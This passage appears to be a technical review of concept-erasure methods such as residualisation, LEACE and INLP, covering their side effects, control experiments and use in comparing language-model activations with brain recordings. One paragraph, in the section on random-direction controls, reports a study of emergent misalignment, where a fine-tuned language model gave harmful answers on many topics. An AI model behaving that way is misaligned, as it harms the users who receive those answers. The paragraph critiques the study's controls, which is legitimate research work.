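Letting the edit be a nonlinear function of the activation does not help here. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* derives the smallest edit, among all functions of the activation, that removes all covariance with the label. Its formula is the residualisation formula with the true label replaced by each class's probability given the activation. These probabilities are hard to estimate in high dimensions, and in the 0/1 example the edit still deletes the feature.

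### Losing whatever goes with the property

Linear erasers act on any covariance with the label, whatever its cause. Suppose an activation encodes two properties, z and w, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

x = az + cw + noise

Here a and c are vectors, and the noise is unrelated to either property. The correlation between z and w is r. A regression of x on z alone has the slope a + rc, because z partly predicts w. Subtracting its prediction leaves

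x − (a + rc)z = c(w − rz) + noise

The subtraction removes az, as intended, but it also removes rcz, which was part of the activation's encoding of w. The covariance between the residual and w is (1 − r²)c. If a is zero, the activation doesn't encode z, but the subtraction still removes rcz.

For example, in a set of 100 nouns, a coordinate might be 1 for animate nouns and 0 for inanimate ones. It doesn't encode grammatical number, but most of the animate nouns happen to be singular, so its average is higher for singular nouns (0.8) than for plural ones (0.2). Residualising on number subtracts these averages.

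| Nouns | Count | Original | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular, animate | 40 | 1 | 0.2 |
| singular, inanimate | 10 | 0 | −0.8 |
| plural, animate | 10 | 1 | 0.8 |
| plural, inanimate | 40 | 0 | −0.2 |

The correlation between animacy and number is 0.6, so removing number reduces the gap between the averages for animate and inanimate nouns from 1 to 0.64 (1 − 0.6²). If a brain region responds only to animacy, a linear regression from the coordinate explains all of its response before the removal and 64 per cent afterwards. A researcher seeing this drop could wrongly conclude that the region responds to number.

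LEACE does more damage here if this coordinate is the whole activation, because it has to erase the coordinate completely. If a second coordinate encodes number, LEACE can use it to correct the first, and 64 per cent of the response again remains explainable.

Oota and colleagues acknowledge that their method also removes any information correlated with the property in their data, and suggest using larger datasets to reduce the problem. More data would reduce chance correlations, which matter when all the words come from a single story, but not correlations that are part of the language, such as the tendency of longer sentences to have deeper parse trees.

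### Probes that rely on other features

Erasers built from probes have a further problem, because a probe may use a correlated feature it doesn't need. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this under conditions that should favour the probe. They assumed that the activation splits neatly into features caused by the property and features that serve the network's main task. They also assumed that the first group separates the property's classes perfectly, so the second cannot improve the probe's accuracy.

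The probe in the proof maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. The best probe that uses only the property's features has certain examples nearest its boundary. If the main-task features also separate those examples by the property's label, the probe in the proof will give the main-task features some weight. For example, if the nearest examples lie at (1, 0.5) in one class and (−1, −0.5) in the other, where the first coordinate belongs to the property and the second to the task, a probe along (1, 0) has a margin of 1, and tilting it to (1, 0.5) raises the margin to 1.12. Examples whose task features don't match the property's label in this way make no difference if they lie far enough from the boundary.

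Kumar and colleagues then prove that, as a result, INLP's first projection mixes the two kinds of features and later projections cannot undo the mixing. In the example, projecting out (1, 0.5) changes the task coordinate from m to 0.8m − 0.4p, where p is the property coordinate, so a frozen classifier that used only m now depends on the property. As long as each new probe finds a new direction, further projections keep shrinking the activations until, after enough of them, the activations reach zero. On real data the activations did not shrink to zero, probably because they also contained features unrelated to the property.

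To test these predictions, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that could not have learned to use the property being removed. For one, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to detect contradictions between sentences. The property was the presence of negation words such as "never" and "nobody", which often signal a contradiction, and the training data contained none of these words. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP, using data in which the contradiction and negation labels agreed in a chosen share of examples, κ. When each label has two equally common classes, κ = 0.5 means no correlation. Since the classifier didn't use negation words, a good eraser should not have changed its accuracy.

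For every κ above 0.5, the contradiction classifier fell to chance accuracy. Classifiers for two tasks on Twitter posts, where the property being removed was the author's gender or race, fell below 60 per cent accuracy. None of the three had such a large drop when κ was 0.5. In a synthetic task of detecting number words in sentences of different lengths, accuracy eventually fell to 50 per cent at every κ, but faster when κ was higher. Retraining the classifier after each projection reduced the loss, but accuracy still fell by more than 20 per cent when κ was above 0.8.

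Stopping early is a common precaution, but it can leave the classifier relying on a new feature. In the synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues changed sentence length and measured the effect on the classifier's prediction. At κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about seven projections. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier did not use length.

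Kumar and colleagues conjecture that all probe-based methods fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE don't train probes or need many rounds, but the covariance argument still applies to them. If an activation is related to the property only through the task label, its covariance with the property is proportional to its covariance with the task. An eraser that uses only the activation cannot remove one without the other, so a single projection can destroy all linear information about the task. Residualisation would keep 1 − r² of the covariance with the task, or 64 per cent at κ = 0.8.

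### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to balance the data so that every combination of labels is equally common. In the noun example, that means keeping 10 nouns of each kind. The coordinate then has the same average for singular and plural nouns, so residualisation rightly leaves it unchanged. But balancing discards 60 of the 100 nouns, and it is impossible if some combination never occurs. Hamdan and colleagues warn that selecting data can also introduce new confounding, or inflate test scores by dropping the hard cases. An eraser fitted to balanced data also leaves the property predictable in the original, unbalanced data. Anyone who can still read animacy there can guess "singular" for every animate noun and be right 80 per cent of the time.

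Researchers can sometimes break the correlation by editing the inputs instead of discarding them. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) did this with a reward model, a network that scores answers, using solutions to programming problems. They changed only the comments in the code and used unit tests to establish which solutions were correct. The model scored the correct solution higher than the buggy one 61.5 per cent of the time when only the correct one had comments, but just 50.7 per cent when only the buggy one did. Subtracting the part of the score that surface features predicted reduced this gap from 10.8 to 3.7 percentage points and hardly changed the score differences between correct and buggy code.

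However, the correction did not work reliably on new styles of editing. Of the three that Weon and Kang tried, it overshot on one, reduced the effect of another and amplified the third. In ordinary datasets, where surface features and quality may be correlated, the adjusted scores sometimes agreed better with human labels on the examples that surface features got wrong, but in every such case they agreed less over the whole dataset.

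Oota and colleagues regrouped the classes of three properties because some classes of one property occurred mostly with particular classes of another. Regrouping keeps all the data, but it assumes that the coarser classes capture what matters about the property. If tree depths 5 and 6 share a class, any difference between them stays in the activations. Regrouping also cannot help properties that have only two classes, such as subject number and object number, which remained highly correlated in their data. For most of the six properties, probe accuracy fell only slightly when the others were removed, which suggests that removing one property did limited damage to the rest.

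A third option is to residualise on several properties at once by adding columns for each to the label table. The drop in performance then reflects all of them together, but comparing it with the drop from removing only some of them can separate their contributions. In the noun example, removing animacy alone reduces the explained brain response to zero, so removing number as well has no further effect. This method requires labels for every property. Using separate columns for number and animacy also assumes that their effects add up. Giving each combination its own column avoids that assumption but leaves fewer examples to average for each combination.

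A version that removes less fits the regression to both labels but subtracts only the part attributed to the target. In the noun example, the regression attributes everything to animacy, so nothing is subtracted. Number can still be read from the activations through animacy, and He and colleagues' result on associated properties shows that this is unavoidable if we keep animacy. The split also becomes unreliable when the labels are strongly correlated, because a correlation of r multiplies the variance of the estimated slopes by 1/(1 − r²), which is about 1.6 when r is 0.6 and about 10 when r is 0.95.

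SPLINCE, an erasure method from Holstege and colleagues, cannot remove a property while preserving the task if the two share a whitened direction. They may well share one in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, because the property was unnecessary for classification and the task and property labels were correlated.

These remedies all require knowing which other properties are at risk, and most also require labels for them. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the eraser on a classifier known not to use the property, as a more general safeguard. If the classifier depends on the property after the removal, the eraser introduced that dependence.

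## Testing whether the property has gone

An eraser can leave part of the property behind or remove other information as well. Researchers need to rule out both before they interpret a change in performance. The table lists the main checks in a sensible order to run them.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refit a linear probe and score it on held-out data | Linear traces of the property | Nonlinear traces, and traces visible only within subgroups |
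| Train nonlinear probes | Some nonlinear traces | Traces that only another kind of probe would find |
| Probe for other properties | Collateral damage to those properties | Damage to anything without labels |
| Remove the same number of random directions | Damage that any removal of that rank would do | Damage from losing directions with unusually high variance |
| Remove random directions with the same variance | Damage due to the amount of variance removed | Damage to correlated properties |
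| Remove a randomly generated property | Damage done by the procedure itself | Damage to correlated properties |
| Give the label back and retrain the later layers | Whether the label makes up for the damage | Losses that the label happens to compensate for |

### Refitting the probe

The refit check trains a new probe on the erased activations, because the old probe's failure would show only that the directions it used are gone. The check needs three sets of examples: one to fit the eraser, one to train the new probe and one to score it.

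If the researcher uses the same data to fit the erasure, train the probe and test it, LEACE and unpenalised residualisation guarantee a score at chance, so He and colleagues do not treat that score as evidence about new data. It is still a useful test of the code. If the probe scores above chance, the researcher has made a mistake, or something such as a ridge penalty has kept the class means apart.

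Partial overlap between the sets can cause the opposite error. Suppose a researcher residualises 2,000 nouns on grammatical number, then trains a probe on half of them and tests it on the other half, with equal numbers of singular and plural nouns in each half. The class means are equal over all 2,000 nouns, so if they differ by chance in the training half, the test half must have an equal and opposite difference. The probe learns the difference in the training half and therefore tends to misclassify the test half. A score below chance can come from the split and is not a sign of especially thorough erasure.

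Oota and colleagues' probes for tense, a property with two classes, scored as low as 42.6 per cent on the residuals. The cause is unclear. They trained the original probes on other sentence datasets and do not make clear whether they trained new ones on the residuals. If they reused the original probes, the low scores are only weak evidence that a new probe would also fail.

A score slightly above chance may be noise. To find out how much noise to expect, He and colleagues repeated their test with shuffled labels. They then counted an AUROC as leakage within groups only if it was above 0.523 for the face attributes, or above 0.578 for the chest tubes, where one group had very few positive examples.

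Even if activations pass the refit check at the layer where a property was erased, later layers may rebuild the property from other words in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues therefore also trained probes on those later layers. When they removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no words masked, the probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy.

### What a refitted probe found after single-direction ablation

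In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) applied the refit check to the common practice of projecting out a single probe direction. The main experiments used small four-layer networks with 128-dimensional activations, including a transformer (like BERT), two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). Recurrent and state-space models read a sequence in order and keep a running summary of it, whereas a transformer looks back at earlier inputs through attention.

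Each network learned one of three tasks, giving an answer after every input:

- parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even
- permutation: which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of rearrangements
- brackets: how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

The probe's target was always the correct answer to the task. Jiang trained four copies of each network on each task from different random starting points (seeds), for a total of 60 networks.

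Projecting out the probe's direction did not remove the answer. For the transformer on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 before the projection and 1.000 when the probe was refitted afterwards. For Mamba on parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value. The answer could still be recovered after all of a multi-class probe's directions were removed at once.

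The networks' performance was a misleading test of whether the property had gone. After removal of the direction, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy in the bracket task, while the networks lost at most 4.9 per cent in parity and permutation. The refit check showed that the answer was still in the activations in both cases, so these losses don't establish that the networks rely on a readable count of open brackets, or that they don't rely on a readable parity.

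Jiang illustrates this with an activation that contains a yes-or-no answer y twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first coordinate, projecting out its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read the second coordinate. A network that reads the first coordinate will also fail, while one that reads the second will be unaffected, although the same information remains in both cases. Mean projection and residualisation would remove both copies, because the class means differ along (1, 1).

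### Removing more directions

Jiang then used INLP, which keeps removing probe directions until new probes fail, with a limit of 100 directions. The cost to the network is a relative drop, the share of its advantage over guessing that it loses:

relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (original accuracy − chance)

In nine of the ten combinations of task and network design for parity and permutation, the average relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Removing equally many random directions caused a drop of at most 0.039. The exception was Mamba on parity, with an average relative drop of 0.46 and large differences between seeds.

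These results are the opposite of what single-direction ablation suggested, but the erasure was often incomplete. All four networks reached chance within 100 directions in only three of the ten combinations. For the LSTM on parity, a new probe was still right 86 per cent of the time, even though the network had lost 97 per cent of its advantage.

The large drops are also less surprising because the erased property was the answer itself. In eight of the ten combinations, Jiang erased it at the last layer, where little remains except the step that produces the output. The network must fail if that step can no longer extract the answer from the activations.

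In one of the Mamba networks trained on parity, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, yet the network still solved the task. The answer must have survived in a form that the linear probe could not detect. It may have been encoded nonlinearly, since networks of this kind usually apply a nonlinear rescaling to the last activation before it reaches the output layer.

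Jiang repeated the test on two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on parity and brackets. The test removed at most 256 directions from their 768-dimensional activations, and only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance. On parity, the relative drop was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 when random directions were removed. Jiang treats these drops as lower bounds on the drop from complete erasure, which assumes that removing more directions could only make the drop larger.

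Jiang attributes the difficulty to wider activations holding more redundant copies of the answer. But INLP can need many rounds even when the class means differ along a single line, as an earlier section showed. LEACE would have brought linear probes to chance on its fitting data by removing only one direction for parity and at most five for permutation.

### Probes for what might remain and what should remain

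Since linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces, the next step is to train nonlinear probes, preferably of several kinds, because relying on one can make the erasure look more complete than it is. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested its eraser with three kinds of probe in addition to its main one. On the dataset where they differed most, a four-layer neural network identified the erased property 52.9 per cent of the time, a support vector machine 56.0 per cent, and a method that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours 57.3 per cent, compared with 50.1 per cent for always guessing the majority class.

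Automatic probe selection can also be unreliable. He et al. used a validation set to choose between logistic regression and a neural network, but for the chest X-rays this set contained very few examples of some combinations. For two of the three X-ray models, the procedure sometimes chose the weaker probe. The selected probes detected chest tubes within diagnosis groups with AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648, compared with 0.723 and 0.731 for the neural network alone.

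Jiang compared neural-network probes with linear ones before any erasure and found that the neural networks were at most 0.75 percentage points more accurate at the layers of main interest. The linear probes were already over 99 per cent accurate, so there was almost no room for improvement. The comparison doesn't show whether nonlinear traces remained after the linear ones were removed.

Pont and Garth also fitted separate linear probes within each class of the task label. They found that low leakage overall did not generally mean low leakage within the classes. This agrees with He and colleagues' result for associated properties.

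Probes for other properties test whether the erasure has damaged them too. It helps to run both the original probe, trained before erasure, and one refitted afterwards. The refitted probe shows whether the information is still linearly readable, but it can compensate if the eraser has shrunk or moved that information. The original probe stays fixed, so it better indicates what the model's frozen layers might lose. If the other property is correlated with the erased one, a drop in either score may not mean damage, because the probe may have been using the erased property.

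### Removing something else for comparison

Removing many directions may harm a network, whatever those directions contain. The rank-matched random control, which Elazar and colleagues used with INLP, removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this harms the network as much as removing the property does, the experiment provides no evidence that the network uses the property.

The control matters most when the eraser removes a large part of the activation. In Jiang's bracket task, removing 32 of the transformer's 128 directions caused a relative drop of 0.83 with INLP's directions and 0.04 with random ones. Removing 100 caused drops of 0.93 and 0.59, respectively. The comparison at 32 directions is much more informative, even though INLP had removed less of the property at that point.

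When the eraser removes only one or two directions, the random-direction control is very easy to pass, because a random direction in d dimensions contains on average only 1/d of the total variance. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept's direction with ten random directions. Projecting out the concept's direction reduced the separation between classes by 66.3 per cent on average, while projecting out a random direction reduced it by about 1/d, as expected from geometry alone. The number of draws also limits the strength of the evidence. With ten random directions, the smallest possible p-value for a concept is 1/11, or about 0.09, even if the concept's direction does more damage than all ten. With 500 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

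*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies a language model that gave harmful answers on many topics after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad advice. Projecting a small set of directions out of its activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Projecting out a random set of the same rank had no effect. But the activations had 5,120 dimensions, so each random direction contained only about 0.02 per cent of the variance on average. The real projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. The random control therefore doesn't rule out that removing other high-variance directions would have disrupted learning just as much.

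A variance-matched control addresses the difference in variance between learned and random directions, which can be large. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction contained between 1.6 and 4.8 per cent of the variance in five sets of activations, while random directions averaged between 0.05 and 0.26 per cent. None of the 500 random directions contained as much variance as the learned one in any of the five sets.

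Jiang drew 10,000 random directions for each test and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction. Removing any one of them caused an average relative drop of at most 0.004. Jiang aimed to match the variance to within 20 per cent but accepted looser matches when fewer than 200 directions qualified. This may have happened often, since most probe directions had tens of times the variance of a typical random one. Directions built from the activations' principal components, which are ordered by variance, would be easier to match.

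The natural control for residualisation is to residualise on a meaningless property, because the method doesn't remove a fixed set of directions. Oota and colleagues gave each of the 8,267 words in their story a random label and subtracted from the activations what the labels predicted. This did not significantly change how well the activations matched brain recordings. But a single column of random labels explains on average only about 1/8,267 of the variance, or 0.01 per cent, so a significant change would have been surprising. The control therefore rules out little beyond errors in the procedure. It is more demanding with many categories, because 2,000 random categories would remove about 24 per cent of the variance from the same dataset.

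Oota and colleagues' real labels also differed from the random ones in that, for most properties, all the words in a sentence shared a label. Shuffling the real labels between whole sentences would have kept this pattern. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* projected out a direction chosen using shuffled labels, and found that this left probe performance largely unchanged.

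Another possible control is to give every occurrence of a word the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did to test probes. Elazar and colleagues argue that this is a poor control for erasure. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising words, so erasing what it uses also erases information about word identity, which a language model needs to predict words.

### Giving the label back

Elazar and colleagues' selectivity control tests whether an eraser has removed correlated information along with the target, which random directions and random properties cannot show. They label each erased activation with 32 extra numbers, using a different set for each value of the property, then retrain the layers above the erasure while keeping the rest of the network frozen. If the network recovers its original performance, the label was enough to make up for the damage; otherwise, the eraser removed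 something that the label cannot replace.

Recovery is weaker evidence than a failure to recover, because the eraser may have removed other information that the retrained layers don't need once they have the label. Recovery should count as full only if accuracy reaches the level achieved by adding the labels and retraining without erasing anything. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, that level was 3 to 4 percentage points above the original accuracy.

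The control has a more basic flaw for residualisation, which subtracts a vector that depends only on the label. A linear layer that receives both the residual and the label can add the vector back and rebuild the original activation exactly. In the previous section's example, residualising on number changed the value for singular animate nouns from 1 to 0.2. Adding 0.8 for every singular noun and 0.2 for every plural one also restores all the information about animacy. The network can therefore recover completely, no matter how much correlated information the subtraction removed. The control is more useful for projections, which map different activations to the same point and so can lose information that the label does not restore.

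### Mistakes in the measurement

The probe has to read the same activations that the eraser changes, and Jiang found that this is easy to get wrong because of how the software returns them. Each block of a Mamba network returns its own output separately from the running total to which it will be added, and the activation after the block is the sum of the two. Saving only the running total therefore gives the activation from one block too early. The difference is 31 per cent of the activation's length in the middle of the network and over 90 per cent at either end. For Pythia, the standard software returns the last activation after a final normalisation, but researchers usually apply edits before that step.

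An earlier analysis had suggested that no layer of the pretrained Mamba was sensitive to removing the probe's direction. When Jiang used the same activations for the probe and the edit, removing the direction at layer 19 caused a relative drop of 46 per cent in performance on the bracket task.

Standardisation causes another problem. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. To get the probe's direction in the original activations, they have to divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and the probe gives them equal weights after standardisation. In the original activations the weights are 1 and 100, so the direction lies almost entirely along the second coordinate. Projecting it out removes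 about 0.02 per cent of the variance.

Removing a single direction with little variance may have no effect, regardless of what the network uses. Jiang therefore ignores single-direction results unless the direction has at least three times the variance of a typical random one. Pretrained Mamba on parity failed this test, with an average ratio of 1.0, so its relative drop of 0.02 per cent was uninformative. Residualisation avoids the problem because it treats each coordinate separately. Standardising the activations first and undoing the standardisation afterwards gives the same result.

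Naming the "best" layer for a probe can also mislead. In the bracket task, probes reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice between them was arbitrary. For the small Mamba networks, the chosen layer was layer 2 for two seeds and layer 3 for the other two. Removing the probe's direction caused relative drops of 0.12 to 0.14 at layer 2 and none at layer 3. Averaging the four results would make the networks look inconsistent, even though only the choice of layer differed. Jiang uses the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

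Even without ties, the layer where a probe reads the property most accurately may not be the layer most sensitive to losing the probe's direction. In the pretrained Mamba trained on brackets, probe accuracy peaked at layer 23, but removing the probe's direction there caused a relative drop of 0.7 per cent, compared with 46 per cent at layer 19. Removing one direction does not erase the property, so these figures measure each layer's sensitivity to losing that direction, not how much the network relies on the property.

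### Indicator tasks

A check that uses a trained probe can miss traces of the property that this kind of probe cannot learn to detect. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, recommend adding indicator tasks, which test for the property without training anything. Most of these tasks measure how similar activations are to one another.

In their first experiment, they used RLACE to remove gender bias from BERT's activations for words that are not explicitly gendered, such as "engineer" and "lipstick". They had labelled the words as male- or female-biased according to where their original activations lay along a gender direction. A linear probe's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 99.95 to 48.7 per cent, but two indicators barely changed:

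- The Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether one group is more similar to career words and the other to family words, fell from 1.17 to 1.13. Values above 0.8 count as high.
- The correlation between a word's bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell from 0.638 to 0.601.

Levy and colleagues conclude that the bias survived in a nonlinear form. This is plausible for the neighbour result, since removing a few directions out of 768 hardly changes which activations are close together. The association test result is harder to explain this way, because the test uses cosine similarity, a linear score divided by the lengths of the vectors, and linear erasure makes the average of every linear score equal in both groups. Either differences in length or incomplete erasure that the probe missed could explain the result.

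Their second experiment removed several grammatical properties, including tense, number and person, by applying INLP to each in turn. One version applied each property's projection to the activations before starting on the next property. The other calculated every projection from the original activations and applied them all at the end. The first version left less for probes to detect. For English, the probes' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, fell from 92.8 to 46.4 with the first version and to 64.2 with the second. Random guessing would give 37.5.

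The indicator task used sets of four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped". "Strolling" is the odd one out in grammatical form and "bumped" in meaning. The test picks the word whose activation is least similar to the others. If grammatical form has been erased well, it should rarely pick the grammatical outlier and usually pick the outlier in meaning.

| English activations | Grammatical outlier picked | Outlier in meaning picked |
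|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 77.5% |
| Projected after each property | 20.2% | 41.1% |
| Projected at the end | 3.6% | 88.7% |

Levy and colleagues therefore prefer the second version, and the results for Spanish and Hebrew agree. The test clearly shows that the first version damaged information about meaning. It is weaker evidence that the first version left more grammar behind. Random choice would pick each word 25 per cent of the time, so the rise from 9.4 to 20.2 per cent could mean that the choices had become more random. The second version also left much more grammatical information for linear probes to find, which the indicator did not detect.

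Levy and colleagues acknowledge that indicator tasks may not detect linear separation and recommend keeping probes for that purpose. Indicator tasks also take more work to design, since each property needs its own test. It is also unclear what score would show that a property is absent.

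## Residuals compared with brain recordings, human judgements and word labels

After checking how much of the property remains, a researcher can use the residuals in a separate analysis without running the network again. This might be a regression onto brain recordings, a comparison with people's judgements or a probe for another property. Some studies measure how much worse the analysis performs once the property is removed, and removing other information along with it makes that drop look larger. Others measure how well the analysis still performs, which looks better than it should if some of the property is left in.

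### What a drop means for a linear reader

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Let y be one voxel's response over time. R²(X) is the share of y's variance that a linear regression on the activations X explains, R²(Z) is the share that a regression on the property's labels Z explains, and R²(X, Z) is the share that a regression on both explains. Suppose that every regression is unpenalised, includes a constant and is scored on the data used to fit it.

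Residualisation replaces X with X̃ = X − ZB. This doesn't change what the activations and labels can predict together, because a regression that also has Z can add ZB back. So R²(X̃, Z) equals R²(X, Z). The residual is also uncorrelated with every column of Z, and when two sets of inputs are uncorrelated, the shares of variance they explain add up:

R²(X, Z) = R²(X̃) + R²(Z)

The residual therefore explains R²(X, Z) − R²(Z), which is exactly what the activations add to the labels. The drop caused by the removal is

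R²(X) − R²(X̃) = R²(X) + R²(Z) − R²(X, Z)

This is the variance that the activations and the property explain in common. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for shared variance when partitioning variance in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*. In *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015) obtain the joint term by concatenating the feature sets and fitting one regression to all of them.

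For example, suppose the activations explain 0.10 of a voxel's variance, the property explains 0.04 and both together explain 0.11. The residual then explains 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07, a drop of 0.03 from the original activations. The activations don't account for the other 0.01 that the property explains. Adding the labels to a regression can't lower R² on the fitting data, so the drop is never larger than what the labels explain by themselves. If tense alone explained 0.01 of a voxel's variance and removing it lowered the explained variance by 0.03, something other than tense would also have been removed, or one of the assumptions would have failed.

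The drop can be negative. Suppose an activation has a single coordinate, s + z, where s and z are independent and have equal variance, and the voxel's response is s. The activation explains half of the response's variance, the property z explains none of it, and the two together explain all of it. The residual is s, so removing z raises the explained variance from 0.5 to 1. Statisticians call this suppression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* warns that suppression can inflate both the variance explained by a joint model and the unique contribution credited to one set of predictors. Suppression can also cancel a positive shared part, leaving a drop near zero.

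LEACE gives a different result in this case because it keeps only the linear combinations of the activations that are uncorrelated with the labels. Subtracting the labels' prediction leaves these combinations unchanged, so a regression on the residual could also use all of them. On the fitting data, LEACE's output therefore never explains more variance than the residual, and its drop is at least as large as the shared variance. With the single coordinate s + z, LEACE deletes everything, and the drop is 0.5, compared with −0.5 for residualisation.

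Real studies use ridge penalties and score predictions on held-out recordings, so the identity holds only approximately. Many also remove the property word by word and then average the words within each brain scan. Residuals that are uncorrelated with the labels across words can still be correlated with them across scans. Most studies report correlations instead of explained variance, which makes drops look smaller. In the example above, the correlation falls by 16 per cent, from 0.32 to 0.26, while the explained variance falls by 30 per cent.

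### Meaning beyond single words

Toneva and colleagues tested whether their "supra-word embedding", the part of ELMo's context embedding left after removing the contribution of individual words, still predicted brain activity. Nine people read a chapter of a Harry Potter book in an fMRI scanner, one word every half second. For each voxel, the researchers used ridge regression to predict the response from the embeddings of the words shown in the preceding few seconds. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out data.

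The full context embedding predicted a significant share of voxels in all eight regions that earlier work had linked to language or word meaning. The residual did so in only two, the anterior and posterior temporal lobes. The result for these two regions also held with GPT-2 in place of ELMo, and in a second dataset of six people watching a film. The results for the other six regions are harder to interpret. Toneva and colleagues note that the non-significant result in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which some theories treat as a centre for combining meanings, may reflect low statistical power.

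They repeated the analysis with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons many times a second. Eight people read the same chapter, and the recordings covered 306 sensors in 25-millisecond windows. The full context embedding predicted activity across the whole head, but the residual did not significantly predict activity at any sensor in any window. GPT-2 gave the same result, as did recordings from another person who listened to 70 minutes of stories.

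Nearly all the MEG variance that the context embedding explained was variance it shared with individual words. Toneva and colleagues use this result to show why we can't infer that MEG reflects composed meaning just because the context embedding contains composed meaning and predicts MEG. Without the subtraction, a researcher might have made that inference.

They suggest that the brain may maintain composed meaning through activity that MEG doesn't pick up, such as unsynchronised firing. A null result could also mean that the recordings were too noisy or that the subtraction had removed too much. A complete failure of either is unlikely, because the full embedding predicted the same recordings and the same kind of residual predicted fMRI. There could still be a weak signal that eight readers were too few to reveal.

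Toneva and colleagues add that finding a property such as tense in the residual would not show that tense is what predicts activity in the temporal lobes, because the residual may contain other information that nobody has measured. They propose regressing labelled properties out of the residual and seeing how the predictions change.

### Six linguistic properties in one story

Oota and colleagues ran that kind of test on BERT's ordinary activations. They used recordings from 18 people who listened to an 8,267-word story while a scanner took 2,226 images of each person's brain. They removed six properties from the activations, one at a time, and measured alignment, the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity. At BERT's ninth layer, probe accuracy changed as follows.

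| Property | Classes | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 3 | 70.5% | 45.3% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 3 | 77.2% | 42.6% |
| Sequence of top-level constituents | 2 | 79.9% | 44.6% |
| Tense | 2 | 88.3% | 47.2% |
| Subject number | 2 | 96.4% | 52.8% |
| Object number | 2 | 94.6% | 49.3% |

Removing any one of the six properties from BERT's activations significantly reduced their alignment with the brain recordings at every layer, with the largest reductions in the middle and late layers. Results were similar for GPT-2, and for BERT when the properties were removed with INLP. Much of the alignment remained even after all six properties were removed, so they are far from explaining everything that BERT's activations share with the recordings.

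Removing a random property had no significant effect, which Oota and colleagues take as proof that the loss of linguistic information caused the reductions. This control is weak because, as the previous section explained, regressing out a single column of random labels removes almost nothing from the activations. It is weaker still with fMRI, where about four words fall within each scan, so random labels largely average out, while labels that stay the same for a whole sentence do not. Removing a real property can therefore also remove slow changes in the activations, which are the changes fMRI measures best. Oota and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes whatever is correlated with the property in their data, which would include these slow changes. The result supports the claim that BERT's activations and the recordings share information that varies with tense or tree depth in this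 story, but it doesn't establish that the shared information is tense or tree depth itself.

Oota and colleagues base their claim that syntax matters most on a different analysis, which examined which properties explain why alignment rises and falls across BERT's layers. For each property, they correlated the drop in probe accuracy with the drop in alignment across the 12 layers. For the whole brain, the correlation was 0.45 for top-level constituents and 0.44 for tree depth, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the other four properties.

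The probe scores are a weak basis for this comparison. For top-level constituents, accuracy before the removal hardly varied between layers, from 77 to 80 per cent. Accuracy afterwards varied more, from 43 to 49 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equally common classes. Most of the variation in the drop in accuracy therefore came from the scores after removal, which are a poor measure of how strongly a layer encodes the property.

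Another difficulty is that the drops for different properties overlap, as *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* illustrates. Seven Japanese speakers held conversations in a scanner, and the study used LEACE to remove four kinds of feature from three recent language models. The table gives the percentage fall in alignment for a version of Llama 3.1 while participants were speaking.

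| Feature removed | Label columns | Layer 1 | Layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of phrases | 6 | 32% | 8% |
| Which common words occur | 1,000 | 86% | 42% |
| Parts of speech | 9 | 72% | 29% |
| Purpose of the utterance | 10 | 68% | 26% |

The falls at layer 1 add up to 258 per cent, so the same loss must be counted several times because the features overlap. A one-word reply such as "yes", for instance, is short, contains a particular word and part of speech, and shows that the speaker is listening. To separate the features, the study removes them cumulatively, starting with the simplest, and measures the additional loss from each removal. This prevents double counting, but the result depends on the order, since any loss that features share is attributed to whichever is removed first.

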